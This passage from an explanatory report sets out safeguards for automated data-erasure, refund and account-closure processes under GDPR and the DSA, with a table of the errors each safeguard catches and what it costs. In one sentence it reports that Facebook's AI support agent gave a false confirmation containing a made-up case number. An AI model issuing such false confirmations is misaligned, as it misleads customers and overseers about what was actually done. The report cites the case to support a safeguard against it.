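The AEPD recommends that companies keep the inputs behind a decision so that they can repeat it, but also that they keep logs minimal and let them expire. To balance the two, the retailer could keep the full log until the waiting period and any complaint are over, then reduce it to the short record.

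The confirmation to the customer should come from the program that made the deletion, because a model can generate a false one, as Facebook's support agent did with a case number. Navaie proposes issuing it only after the other systems and partners have confirmed their deletions. If backups still hold a copy, the confirmation should include the date when the company will overwrite them.

### What each safeguard contributes

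| Safeguard | Error it catches | Main cost | Claim it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check using the sender's address or order number | Wrong customer | An extra message for some customers | GDPR compensation for a wrongful erasure |
| Check for exceptions and litigation holds | Erasing records the law requires | Rules that a lawyer must keep up to date | Sanctions for lost evidence |
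| Notice and a short wait | Wrong customer, or too much data | Up to a week of the month | Negligence or GDPR claims over lost records |
| Separate program for the irreversible call | Inputs that contradict the request, and runaway deletions | Engineering work and a short delay | A claim that security was inadequate |
| Matching refunds to returns | Payment to the wrong person | A day or two in a queue | A claim by the customer who is still owed the money |
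| Idempotency key | Second refund | Little, if the payment service supports it | None from the customer, but the retailer avoids having to recover the money |
| Notice, data download and appeal before deleting an account | Wrong closure | Storing evidence for months | Breach of contract, or of the DSA's procedures |
| Human approval of doubtful cases | Errors that the screen makes visible | Staff time | A complaint about a solely automated decision |
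| Confirmations from recipients, and repeating erasures after a restore | Partial erasure | Tracking every system and partner | A complaint that data remain |
| Minimal record of deletion | False confirmation | Secure storage for several years | A regulator's demand for proof |
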